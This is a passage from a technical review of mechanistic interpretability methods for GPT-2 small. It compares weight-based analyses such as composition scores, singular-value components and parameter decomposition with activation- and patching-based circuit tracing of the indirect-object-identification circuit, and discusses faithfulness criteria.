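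Together, the two results suggest that when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 attends to that word and makes it less likely. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. If they are right, "negative name mover" describes one instance of a more general role.

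They also checked how well these idealised inputs predict the head's behaviour on real text. The OV analysis predicted it well. When 10.7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time, close to the 84.70% from the weights. The QK analysis was less successful. On text where the head mattered most, replacing its keys with their effective-embedding part lowered its attention to the most attended tokens by a median of 0.09, when average attention to those tokens was only 0.21. Recomputing attention from the predicted token's direction alone preserved 25% of the head's effect on the output. Including related words and fitting a correction for every token raised this to only 61%.

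McDougall and colleagues' best-known figure, that copy suppression explains 76.9% of what head 10.7 does, comes from an ablation on real text rather than from the weights. The OV and QK halves of that ablation also preserved more than half of the effect for many other late heads, so the figure is less specific to copy suppression than it sounds.

They also ran one of the weight checks that Wang and colleagues did not have time to run, and found that the QK matrix of duplicate-token head 3.0 does tend to match a token's effective embedding with itself.

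### Composition scores

Copying tests describe one head at a time, whereas a circuit also needs connections. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage and colleagues, introduced a score for how strongly an earlier head $a$ can feed a later head $b$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\lVert W^{b}\, W_{OV}^{a}\rVert_F}{\lVert W^{b}\rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{a}\rVert_F}$$

$\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The matrix $W^b$ depends on which of the later head's inputs receives the signal.

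| Composition | $W^b$ | What the signal affects | Example from the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | $(W_{QK}^{b})^{T}$ | where head $b$ looks from the current position | S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9 |
| Key | $W_{QK}^{b}$ | which positions attract head $b$ | previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5 |
| Value | $W_{OV}^{b}$ | what head $b$ passes on | duplicate-token head 3.0 to S-inhibition head 7.9 |

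As a small example of value composition, suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates and head $a$ writes only to the first. One later head reads the first coordinate, and another reads the second:

$$W_{OV}^{a} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV}^{b} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 3 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV}^{c} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

The product $W_{OV}^{b}W_{OV}^{a}$ has a single non-zero entry, 6, so the score is 6/(3 × 2) = 1, which means head $b$ reads exactly what head $a$ writes. The product $W_{OV}^{c}W_{OV}^{a}$ is all zeros, so its score is 0. Doubling any of the matrices would change neither score, because the score measures how well the directions line up, not the strength of the signal.

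In GPT-2 small the scores are much harder to interpret. Merullo and colleagues computed them for pairs of heads that patching had already connected, and these pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones. They cite earlier work that found similar noise in models larger than the toy models where the scores had been useful.

Some arithmetic shows why this could happen even if the connections are real. Each head can read and write along 64 directions in a 768-dimensional stream. If two heads use all 64 equally and their directions are unrelated, chance overlap alone gives them a score of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. If one of the directions head $a$ writes is instead exactly one that head $b$ reads, the heads have a dedicated channel, but the score rises only to about 0.039. Ordinary variation between heads could easily hide a difference that small.

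### Splitting a head into components

Merullo and colleagues' remedy was to score each direction separately. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=0}^{63} s_i\, u_i v_i^{T}$$

Each term reads how much of the input lies along one direction, $v_i$, multiplies that amount by the singular value $s_i$, and writes the result along another direction, $u_i$. The reading directions are all at right angles to each other, as are the writing directions. In the example with one private channel, the component carrying that channel would score 0.125 against the whole later head, while the other 63 would score about 0.036, so that component would be easy to see.

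The real scores showed this pattern for two of the three types of composition. In query composition with name mover 9.9, one component of S-inhibition head 8.6, which Merullo and colleagues label 8.6.2, scored five standard deviations above the average, far higher than the head's other components. The other S-inhibition heads each had a dominant component too. In value composition with the S-inhibition heads, two components of duplicate-token head 3.0 stood out. But no component stood out in key composition between 4.11 and 5.5. Wang and colleagues had also left this connection unchecked, and it is the textbook example of how an induction head gets its information. Either the connection uses many directions at once or this method misses it for some other reason.

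Merullo and colleagues then ran the model to test whether the dominant components mattered, deleting one at a time and measuring how much more 9.9 attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Deleting the top-scoring component of one S-inhibition head generally reduced this gap by 7–14%, but had little effect for 7.3. In another test, they kept only one component in each S-inhibition head. The gap fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the top-scoring components, and to 0.04 when they kept those with the largest singular values. The component with the largest singular value is therefore evidently not the one through which an S-inhibition head influences the name movers' attention.

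The components also showed more clearly what the S-inhibition heads write. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one component's direction, and changing the multiple determined whether head 9.9 attended less to the first name or the second, whichever names they were. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that position matters more than which name is used.

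Merullo and colleagues tried to recover the IOI circuit without running the model. They started with a component of S-inhibition head 7.9 and computed its composition with earlier and later heads. The heads of the published circuit stood out better than they had with whole matrices. However, Merullo and colleagues judged this by eye and didn't count how many heads outside the circuit scored just as high. More importantly, the starting component belonged to a head that patching had already identified. The result shows that someone who knows one head in the circuit can find many of the others from the weights, but not that anyone could have found the circuit from the weights alone.

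A search for other heads that feed 9.9 found head 8.3, which patching had not identified. Its component 8.3.0 composes more strongly with 9.9's QK matrix than any other component in the model does, but deleting it changed the attention gap by less than 0.01. Judging by weights alone would therefore have overstated the head's role in the IOI circuit. Merullo and colleagues found that 8.3 tends to attend to words that could plausibly come next. In "I saw the book. I am reading the", it gave "book" about 35% of its attention on average, compared with about 5% when the verb didn't fit the noun. The connection to 9.9 may well be useful for ordinary text, but the model barely uses it on the IOI task.

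### Whether singular directions mean anything

Every matrix, even a random one, has a singular value decomposition, so the directions in the decomposition need not correspond to anything the model represents. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examines when they correspond to features, here meaning directions in the residual stream that each stand for some property of a token.

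Franco and colleagues trained a toy model with 20 features represented in 10 dimensions and one attention head, which had to attend whenever one feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the head's QK matrix had one large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along those two features. They also proved a version of this result. If $x$ is the query feature the head should respond to, the singular vector is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}x$, where $\Sigma$ is the sum of $f f^{T}$ over all the features $f$ in the query token. The alignment is exact when the features are spread evenly in every direction, because $\Sigma$ is then a multiple of the identity matrix. Otherwise, the singular vector generally tilts away from $x$. In two dimensions, for example, if the features have four times as much squared length along the second axis as along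 the first, a feature pointing along (1, 1) gives a singular vector along (1, 0.25), which is 31 degrees off.

Singular vectors are always at right angles, so several features can align with them only if the features are at right angles too. In a larger toy model with 20 pairs of relevant features, training arranged the features this way by itself. Franco and colleagues also report evidence from GPT-2 and Pythia for a prediction that follows from alignment, namely that a few singular directions should account for most of a head's attention to a given token. (Methods such as ACC++ combine weights with activations.)

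This gives Merullo and colleagues' approach some theoretical support, but the theory doesn't fully fit their case. It concerns QK matrices, while the components that stood out in the IOI circuit came from OV matrices. It also assumes that a head's training target was a clean set of feature pairs, and no one knows whether this is true of the heads in GPT-2 small.

### Self-repair without ablation

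Wang and colleagues left self-repair unexplained, and McDougall and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weights. When a name mover attends to "Mary", it writes its output to the residual stream, where a later head can use it as a query. They asked whether that query makes the later head attend more or less to "Mary".

The following matrix answers the question for every pair of tokens:

$$M = E^{T}\,(W_{OV}^{\text{mover}})^{T}\; W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\; E$$

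Here $E$ holds the tokens' effective embeddings. Each row of $M$ corresponds to a token the name mover might have copied, and each column to a token the later head might attend to. McDougall and colleagues restricted $M$ to the 141 names that are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. They then ranked each diagonal entry, where the copied name and the attended name are the same, against the other entries in its column. A median rank near 1 means the later head attends preferentially to names the name mover has copied, and a median near 141 means it avoids them.

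They did this for each name mover paired with each head in layers 10 and 11. The negative name movers attended more to copied names, and the backup heads attended less to them. This suggests an explanation for self-repair. In the intact model, the name movers' output reduces the backup heads' attention to "Mary". When an experimenter removes that output, the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it, while the negative name movers attend to it less and suppress it less. Both changes raise the logit of the right answer.

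Experiments on IOI prompts support the part about the negative name movers. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' contribution to those heads with its value from a prompt with three unrelated names, the heads no longer attended much more to "Mary" than to the first "John". The difference in attention was only 0.08 for 10.7 and almost zero for 11.10. The backup heads are less well understood. Removing the "Mary" unembedding direction from the name movers' output had little effect on most of them, so they must be responding to some other part of that output. The matrix $M$ includes that part, but we can't tell from $M$ what it represents.

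This account cannot apply to two of the eight backup heads in the published circuit. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and come before 10.0, so no name mover's output reaches them. Removing the name movers can't change what these two heads write, only how later MLP blocks and the final normalisation act on it. Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads by their effect after the ablation, rather than by how much that effect had grown, which may be why these two were included.

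### Learned components

A singular value decomposition gives a head at most 64 components, all at right angles to each other. Parameter decomposition removes both restrictions. It trains a large set of components, each reading along one direction and writing along another, so that a few at a time can replace the original matrix.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied such a method to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, with 6,144 components for each. The method, ASPD (Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition), approximates a matrix's output at token $t$ as

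$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_c g_{t,c}\,\left(v_c^{T}x_t\right)u_c$$

where $x_t$ is the input and $g_{t,c}$ is a gate that is 1 when component $c$ is active and 0 otherwise. About 32 components per matrix are active at each token. The gates depend on the residual stream, and the components come from training on two billion tokens of text. ASPD therefore describes how the weights act on ordinary text, which makes it less purely weight-based than a composition score.

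In a benchmark on the first MLP block of GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues gave a language model four passages on which a component was active and one on which a different component was active. The model identified the odd passage 68% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The figure was 37% for components from VPD, a competing method that Bushnaq and colleagues published in April 2026 and that Cao and colleagues ran themselves. In an editing test, deleting the components most responsible for a chosen feature was about three times as well targeted as deleting random ones, but only 4% of the resulting change in feature activations was in the chosen feature.

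Cao and colleagues explain the IOI circuit by following the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" through six heads. At "went", previous-token head 4.11 writes one component for tokens that follow any name and another for tokens that follow names like "John", "James" or "Joan". Induction head 5.5 then matches a component for names at the second "John" with a component for tokens that follow a name at "went". When they deleted this pair of components from the weights, the head's induction pattern disappeared. An output component of 5.5 and a "duplicate name" component of head 3.0 both feed S-inhibition head 8.6, whose output influences the queries of name mover 9.6.

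This is more specific than "4.11 feeds 5.5", and it provides a candidate for the key-composition link that Merullo and colleagues' method couldn't isolate. But the components are too general to solve the task. In the same sentence, "and" follows the name "Mary", so a head that attends to any token after a name should attend to "and" as well as "went". Something has to link the second "John" to "went" specifically, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they found no component in 5.5 for "the token after John".

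Head 9.6 raises a similar problem. The component with the strongest effect at "Mary" stands for "female, woman", and it promotes women's names and suppresses men's. That is enough to choose between Mary and John, but not between Mary and Anna. The published circuit is supposed to work for names drawn at random, and an analysis of one prompt with a woman's name and a man's name can't distinguish a general name mover from one that relies on gender.

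This evidence also depends on the published circuit. Cao and colleagues "started with the blueprint" from Wang and colleagues and used it to decide which heads to examine, at which token positions, and in which order. They then used attribution patching on the IOI prompt to select components within those heads. They didn't test whether the same procedure would produce an equally convincing explanation for heads outside the circuit. Their results can refine the description of what 4.11, 5.5 and the others do, but add little evidence that these are the right heads.

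### What the weights leave out

A high composition score shows that one head *could* influence another. It does so on a given task only if the first head writes along the shared direction and the second head's attention responds. Component 8.3.0, for example, has the highest score of any component feeding 9.9 but almost no effect on IOI. A researcher therefore has to run the model on IOI prompts to show that a connection belongs to the IOI circuit.

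Layer normalisation is a second obstacle. Before a head reads the residual stream, GPT-2 small subtracts the mean of the stream's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Researchers can absorb everything except the division into the neighbouring weights without changing the model's output. The divisor depends on the whole stream at that position, so it is unknown until the model runs. Cao and colleagues ignored the normalisation between layers when they scored connections, and McDougall and colleagues rescaled their idealised inputs to a fixed length.

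How much this matters depends on the test. Dividing every logit by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so it can't alter which names pass the copying test. Attention is more sensitive to the division. If a head gives two tokens scores of 4 and 0, the first receives 98% of its attention. If the stream doubles in size for unrelated reasons, the query is halved, the scores become 2 and 0, and the first token's share falls to 88%. The weights can therefore be more reliable evidence of which token gets the most attention than of how much it gets.

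Position encoding limits these methods in other models, though not in GPT-2 small. Merullo and colleagues note that they can't compute query and key composition scores in the same way for models with rotary position embeddings. These embeddings rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so the product $W_{QK}$ is not one fixed matrix.

MLP blocks are the largest gap in what can be read from the weights. Once a head's attention is fixed, multiplying matrices describes its OV output exactly, but every unit in an MLP block applies a non-linear function to its input, so no single matrix captures what the block does. McDougall and colleagues could include the first block only by treating it as a lookup table with one entry per token. Later blocks receive mixtures of information from many positions, and nobody can list all the possible inputs. A head may also influence a later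 head through an MLP block. The composition score between the two heads doesn't include that route, so a low score doesn't rule out a connection. For IOI, this leaves the contribution of the later blocks unexplained. In the greater-than circuit, MLP blocks carry out the central step, so composition scores between heads don't cover it.

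## Where weight-based and activation-based circuits agree and disagree

Several recent methods also run the model to get information that the weights alone don't provide. They take directions from the weights, then measure how much each component writes along those directions on a given prompt. These methods don't need corrupted prompts, so their circuits are a partly independent check on the circuits that patching finds.

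### Tracing why a head attends

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, used the singular value decomposition of a head's QK matrix to split its attention score into 64 terms. Leaving out the head's bias terms, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=0}^{63} \sigma_k\,(x_i^{T}u_k)(v_k^{T}x_j)$$

A term is large only if position $i$ contains a lot of direction $u_k$ and position $j$ contains a lot of direction $v_k$. On IOI prompts, a few terms usually account for the whole score. Franco and Crovella dropped the largest set of terms that added up to zero or less, treating it as noise. If the terms were 6, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, the last four would add up to −0.5, so only 6 and 3 would be kept as signal. In GPT-2 small, this typically left 20 or fewer terms, and often just two or three. Franco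 and Crovella then measured how much each earlier head had written along the directions in those terms.

The directions that mattered depended on the prompt. A composition score can't reflect this, because it is the same for every prompt.

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) developed the idea into a method called attention-causal communication (ACC). ACC searches for the smallest set of earlier components, and the fewest directions, without which a head would not have attended to a given token. To make the search manageable, Franco and Crovella replaced the attention weight with "relative attention", the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. Relative attention is linear, so it can be divided exactly among the components that wrote to the residual stream.

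However, softmax isn't linear, so the replacement can mislead. Suppose a head gives four tokens scores of 4, 3, 0 and 0, and a component pushes the last two down to −10. The relative attention to the first token rises from 3 to 9.7, but its share of the attention rises only from 71% to 73%.

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, corrected this in a version called ACC++, which works with the attention weight itself. It traces a circuit for one prompt as follows:

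1. Start with the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer, and take a head among them together with a pair of tokens, such as name mover 9.9 attending from "to" to "Mary".
2. Separate the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier components, and project each output onto the head's 64 singular directions. For a head in layer 9, this gives roughly 7,500 candidate signals on the query side and as many on the key side.
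3. Score each signal by its contribution to the attention weight.
4. Remove signals, starting with the highest score, until the attention falls below 2.5/$d$, where $d$ is the number of tokens the head could attend to.
5. Record the removed signals as edges, and repeat the procedure for the heads that sent them.

If attention were spread evenly, each token would receive 1/$d$, so the threshold is 2.5 times an even share. In a 15-token prompt, the attention from the last token has to fall below 17%. Franco and colleagues chose the threshold by looking at the distribution of attention weights and describe it as a heuristic.

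The score in step 3 is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_{is} - \sum_{j} C_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt$$

where $C_{ij}$ is what signal $i$ adds to the attention score of token $j$, $s$ is the token the head attends to, and $p(t)$ is the attention pattern after multiplying all the scores by $t$. The pattern is even at $t=0$ and matches the model's own at $t=1$. The expression in brackets is positive when the signal raises token $s$ by more than it raises the competing tokens on average, so a signal that raises every token equally gets no credit.

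Most ACC++ signals use a single singular direction, and ACC++ graphs have fewer nodes and edges on average than those of ACC.

### How well the traces match the published circuits

Franco and colleagues repeated the tests of the older method, ACC, on IOI, greater-than and a task about gendered pronouns. They scored each circuit against the published one by precision (the share of the found circuit that is in the published one), recall (the share of the published circuit that was found) and F1, which combines the two. ACC++ scored about as well as ACC, with smaller graphs. The comparison also included ACDC, EAP and edge pruning, a method by Bhaskar and colleagues that trains an adjustable gate on every edge to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible. Franco and colleagues conclude that ACC++ recovers circuits structurally consistent with those of the patching methods.

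F1 scores alone don't support that conclusion, because two methods can have the same score without finding the same circuit. If the reference has 26 heads and each method finds 13 of them and no other heads, both have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. But the two sets of 13 may not overlap at all, which would give them a Jaccard index of 0. The scores do measure agreement with path patching, at least for IOI, since Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the reference circuit. Showing that ACC++ agrees with ACDC or EAP would require comparing their circuits directly.

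ACC++ signals also seem to affect the model's answers, not just its attention. When Franco and colleagues removed or amplified these signals, IOI performance changed substantially. Doing the same to random signals had a much weaker effect.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tested each connection in the IOI circuit. Their method, UNPACK, divides credit for the right answer's logit among the components that contributed to it. It then divides each component's credit among the earlier components that supplied its input, and continues back to the words of the prompt. UNPACK keeps attention patterns and the activations of MLP units fixed at their values from the run, so each component's input is a sum of earlier contributions. At each head, it splits the credit equally between the query, key and value, and records which of them each share passed through.

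Wang and colleagues had specified which of these inputs each of several connections uses. To test those claims, Chen and colleagues started UNPACK from the receiving heads on 100 prompts and ranked the earlier heads, except those in layer 0, by credit.

| Published connection | Input | How often UNPACK found it | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition to name movers | query | 100% | 1 |
| Duplicate-token to S-inhibition | value | 95% | 1 |
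| Induction to S-inhibition | value | 96% | 2 |
| Previous-token to induction | key | 98% | 3 |

The results are specific to the input. On the key side of the name movers, the S-inhibition heads appeared only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10. This specificity is good evidence for the published wiring, because UNPACK does not use patching and could have identified different heads.

The last row shows what seems to be a real connection that the weights-only score probably missed. When Merullo and colleagues scored key composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5 from the weights, no component stood out. But UNPACK almost always finds this type of connection when it can use the contents of the residual stream.

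The test leaves out layer 0, which removes two of the three duplicate-token heads, so the second row covers only head 3.0. UNPACK also picks out connections that aren't in the published account. Induction heads appeared in the name movers' queries 63% of the time, with a median rank of 4, although Wang and colleagues described them as acting on the name movers through the S-inhibition heads. UNPACK can therefore support a connection that someone has already proposed, but its rankings alone wouldn't have produced the published circuit.

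### The same head driven in two ways

ACC++ produces a circuit for each prompt, so Franco and colleagues could ask whether GPT-2 small solves every IOI prompt in the same way. They built 3,000 prompts from 15 templates. The indirect object came first in half of the prompts ("Mary and John … John", called ABBA) and second in the other half ("John and Mary … John", called BABA). They traced every prompt that the model answered correctly and grouped the circuits by similarity.

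In GPT-2 small, the circuits separated cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, and the wording of the template made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, the circuits grouped by wording instead, with little sign of a split by name order.

Franco and colleagues found the sharpest grouping when they compared both edges and the singular directions those edges used. The grouping was weaker when they compared only heads and MLP blocks, or only edges. Much of the difference between the two groups therefore lies in the signals passed between components.

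Head 9.9 is the clearest example. It appears in the representative circuit of both groups, but the query signals it receives in one group point in roughly the opposite direction from those in the other (their cosine similarity is negative). In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. In ABBA prompts, the right answer is the first name, so this signal would point to the wrong person, and 9.9 relies instead on more general cues about sentence structure.

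A language model wrote these labels after reading the passages on which each signal was strongest, and Franco and colleagues call such interpretations suggestive. The passages do fit the label, and include "IRS-2" following "IRS-1" and code in which y follows x. The account also agrees with the earlier interventions in which position mattered more than the name.

Other heads substitute for each other. Head 3.2 in the BABA circuit receives almost the same query signals as head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit. A patching study that averages over both orders might include both heads without showing that they belong to different circuits.

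### Ranking components by gradients on their weights

*Beyond Patching* introduces Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which uses the gradient of the task loss with respect to each weight. This gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. EAP also uses gradients, but takes them with respect to activations.

SCA averages the gradients over paraphrases of each prompt, so that the effects of a particular wording tend to cancel out. It then groups the weights into 24 blocks, one for attention and one for the MLP in each layer. Within each block, it uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for 95% of the gradients' squared length.

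A component's score is the product of two numbers. The first measures how closely the directions of the block's gradients match across prompts. For two gradients, it would be 1 if they pointed the same way, 0.71 if they were at right angles and 0 if they pointed in opposite directions. The second is the component's share of the block's main directions, adjusted for how many weights the component has.

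On IOI in GPT-2 small, *Beyond Patching* reports a precision of 1.0 for SCA's top-ten slices, meaning that every head ranked there belongs to the published circuit. Ten heads picked at random would include about two from the circuit. The agreement is strong but covers only the top of the ranking. The circuit has 26 heads, so ten can make up at most 38% of it, and precision doesn't account for the circuit heads left out. Across twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, *Beyond Patching* reports that SCA performed comparably to or better than EAP and its variants.

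SCA is only partly independent of patching. It ranks components without corrupted prompts, but *Beyond Patching* evaluates the ranking by replacing the top components' activations with those from a corrupted prompt and measuring how quickly the output changes. SCA's gradients also come from running the model on task prompts. For each head, SCA scores only the value and output weights, not the query or key weights.

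### Connections through MLP blocks

ACC++ and composition scores both have trouble with MLP blocks, and transcoders offer a way around the problem. A transcoder is a separate network that approximates one MLP layer using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it writes to the residual stream.

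Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use a formula from Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) for the contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token:

$$\text{contribution} = \underbrace{a}_{\text{depends on the prompt}} \times \underbrace{\left(f_{\text{dec}} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}\right)}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}$$

Here $a$ is the activation of the earlier feature, $f_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector and $f_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of the later feature. Weights and activations can therefore disagree. A connection with a weight term of 2 contributes nothing on a prompt where the earlier feature is inactive, while one with a weight term of 0.3 contributes 3 if the earlier feature has an activation of 10.

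A similar formula for attention heads multiplies the attention from one token to another by how strongly the head's OV matrix turns the attended token into something the later feature responds to. In greater-than, this could measure how much the start year "32" contributes through head 7.10 to a feature in MLP block 10, which would extend the analysis to the step where the comparison happens. But the formula takes the attention pattern as given, so it doesn't explain why the head attended to the year.

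Golimblevskaia and colleagues built WeightLens, a method based on the part of the formula that depends only on the weights. It identifies tokens and earlier features whose connection to a given feature is unusually strong, then runs the model to check whether those tokens activate the feature. They applied it to GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

*Circuit Insights* reports, as a qualitative observation, that many of the strong connections in the weights also appear in attribution graphs, which trace contributions between features on a particular input. It also reports that some strong connections don't hold in every context, and that it is hard to tell from the weights which ones are noise. According to the paper, Ameisen and colleagues had run into the same problem. When they averaged contributions over a dataset, the results often differed substantially from the raw weights.

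Transcoders add another source of error. Each one only approximates the layer it imitates, so a strong connection between two of its features may not exist in GPT-2 small.

### The negative name movers on a different task

In the examples so far, running the model has corrected or completed a conclusion from the weights, but the weights can also correct or complete a conclusion from running the model. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) re-examined studies of what language models do when a prompt contradicts a fact they have learned. A typical prompt is "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can repeat "Indonesian" or recall "English".

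The heads of most interest in GPT-2 small were 10.7 and 11.10, the two negative name movers of the IOI circuit. Ortu and colleagues had found that these heads favour the true answer, and called them factual recall heads. Multiplying such heads' attention to the false word makes the model give the true answer more often. Campregher and colleagues reproduced this effect, which peaked when attention was multiplied by 10.

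These prompts can't show whether the heads recognise and suppress falsehoods or suppress any word that the model is about to repeat, because the only word to repeat is false. Campregher and colleagues therefore tested prompts that stated a true fact, and found that strengthening the heads could suppress the right answer too. They conclude that the heads suppress copying in general.

McDougall and colleagues had already reached that conclusion about 10.7 in 2023. Their test of its OV matrix used no prompts, so the result can't depend on whether a statement is true. The label "factual recall head" came from interventions on a narrow set of prompts. It correctly described the head's effect on those prompts, but the weights gave a better indication of how the head would behave on others.

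The agreement is not complete. Campregher and colleagues also found that the strength of this suppression depends on the subject matter, especially in the larger Pythia-6.9B. McDougall and colleagues' test of the OV matrix doesn't predict such differences in GPT-2 small. The differences could still come from where the head attends or from what earlier layers predict.

### What each method takes from the weights

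Of the methods in the table, only composition scores and reading an OV matrix directly use weights alone, and neither produces a complete circuit. Researchers who compare "weight-based" and "activation-based" circuits are usually comparing patching with a method that uses both weights and activations.

| Method | From the weights | From running the model | Corrupted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition scores | everything | nothing | no |
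| Reading an OV matrix as tokens | everything | nothing | no |
| WeightLens | candidate tokens and connections | a check that the tokens activate the feature | no |
| ACC and ACC++ | singular directions of the QK matrices | what each component wrote on the prompt | no |
| UNPACK | how each component reads the stream | component outputs, attention patterns and MLP activations | no |
| SCA | the list of weights to score | gradients on paraphrased prompts | only for evaluation |
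| Path patching, ACDC, EAP | nothing directly | activations or gradients on pairs of prompts | yes |

WeightLens also depends on activations indirectly, because its transcoders learned to imitate the MLP layers from the model's behaviour on text.

### Why the circuits differ, and how to tell

If the weights contain a strong connection that patching doesn't find, the model may not use it on the task, as with component 8.3.0 and name mover 9.9. A researcher can check by comparing how much the sending head writes along the shared direction on task prompts and on text where the connection should matter. For 8.3, such text includes sentences where a plausible next word has already appeared. If the head writes very little along that direction on IOI prompts, the connection is inactive there. If it writes a lot and deleting the component still has no effect, another component may be supplying the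 same information, and the next step is to remove both together.

Patching can also find an effect where the weights show no direct connection, likely because an MLP block lies in between. In the ACC++ circuit for an ABBA prompt, MLP blocks 0, 1, 2, 7 and 8 mark the name "Justin" as a proper noun, which increases the attention it receives from name movers 9.9 and 10.0. ACC++ records what these blocks send but does not trace what caused it. A head that works by changing the input of block 7 would therefore have an effect under patching but no edge to 9.9 in the ACC++ circuit.

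An experimenter can test this explanation by path patching from the head to the query of 9.9 twice, once letting the MLP blocks recompute, as Wang and colleagues did, and once holding them at their original values. If the logit difference fell by 0.5 in the first run and by 0.1 in the second, most of the effect would pass through MLP blocks, and a low composition score between the two heads would not be evidence against the effect.

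Some disagreements come from the choice of prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that replacing only the names in IOI prompts with others of the same token length changed the structure of the circuits found by EAP. The connection between two weight matrices doesn't depend on the names. If a component is in a weight-based circuit but missing from a patched one, the researcher can repeat the patching with several kinds of corrupted prompt. If the component appears with some kinds but not others, it was missing because of the contrast between the clean and corrupted prompts.

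Methods that use no contrast have the opposite weakness, because they count components that do the same thing on every prompt. Chen and colleagues found that UNPACK gave layer 0 components a lot of credit whether or not the prompt contained the IOI task. They compared IOI prompts with matched sentences in which no name was repeated. Components of the published circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared in the relevant connections 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the matched sentences, while components outside the circuit dropped by at most 19 points. In layer 0, neither group changed much. If a component gets the same credit without the task, it is acting like a constant, and patching between two similar prompts would correctly give it no credit.

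This comparison supports the published circuit less well in layer 0. The circuit's only heads there are 0.1 and 0.10, duplicate-token heads that are supposed to detect the repeated name. Their credit should have dropped when no name was repeated, but it barely did. They may behave the same way on any sentence, or the credit UNPACK assigns them may reflect something other than their response to the repetition.

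Finally, two methods may be counting different things. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) describes the published IOI circuit as 26 heads at particular token positions, with every MLP block left running. ACDC and edge pruning select edges. ACC++ selects signals that affect where heads attend, so its graph of GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible edges, all into heads, compared with 32,491 in the usual graph. Its edges don't represent the published connection from the induction heads to the values of the S-inhibition heads, because values affect what a head passes on, not where it attends. An edge-by-edge comparison would count this as a disagreement even if both methods were right.

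Circuits described in different units can be compared by converting both to the most detailed unit they share, often the list of heads, and recalculating the Jaccard index. If the index rises to nearly 1, the methods agree about location and their edges were not comparable. If it stays low, they disagree about which heads matter, and one of the other explanations must apply. This doesn't require running the model again, so it makes sense to do it before any new patching.

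## Faithfulness scores and what they leave open

Researchers usually support a proposed circuit with a faithfulness score, which measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues added two further criteria, completeness and minimality, because a circuit can reproduce the behaviour while missing part of the mechanism or including heads that do nothing.

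### Three criteria for one circuit

Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference, and $F(C)$ the average with every head outside the circuit $C$ ablated. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$. The full model's logit difference was 3.56 and the gap for their 26-head circuit was 0.46, so the circuit kept 3.10, or 87%.

Wang and colleagues designed completeness to catch circuits that miss a parallel copy of the mechanism, as in their example of two identical sub-circuits. If an experimenter removes the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the model, the two should still have similar logit differences. The incompleteness score is

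$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

and it should be small for every $K$ inside the circuit. In the example, let $K$ be the whole of the mechanism that the circuit contains. The circuit then has nothing left to answer with, but the model still has its other copy, so the score is large.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and all the scores were small. They then ran a greedy search, adding heads to $K$ one at a time to make the score as large as possible. The score reached 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. They could not interpret the sets the search found, which mixed heads from several classes. So the circuit resembles the model when both are intact, but the two can behave very differently when the same heads are removed from both.

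Minimality requires every head $v$ in the circuit to make a difference in at least one situation. For each head there should be some set $K$ for which

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)|$$

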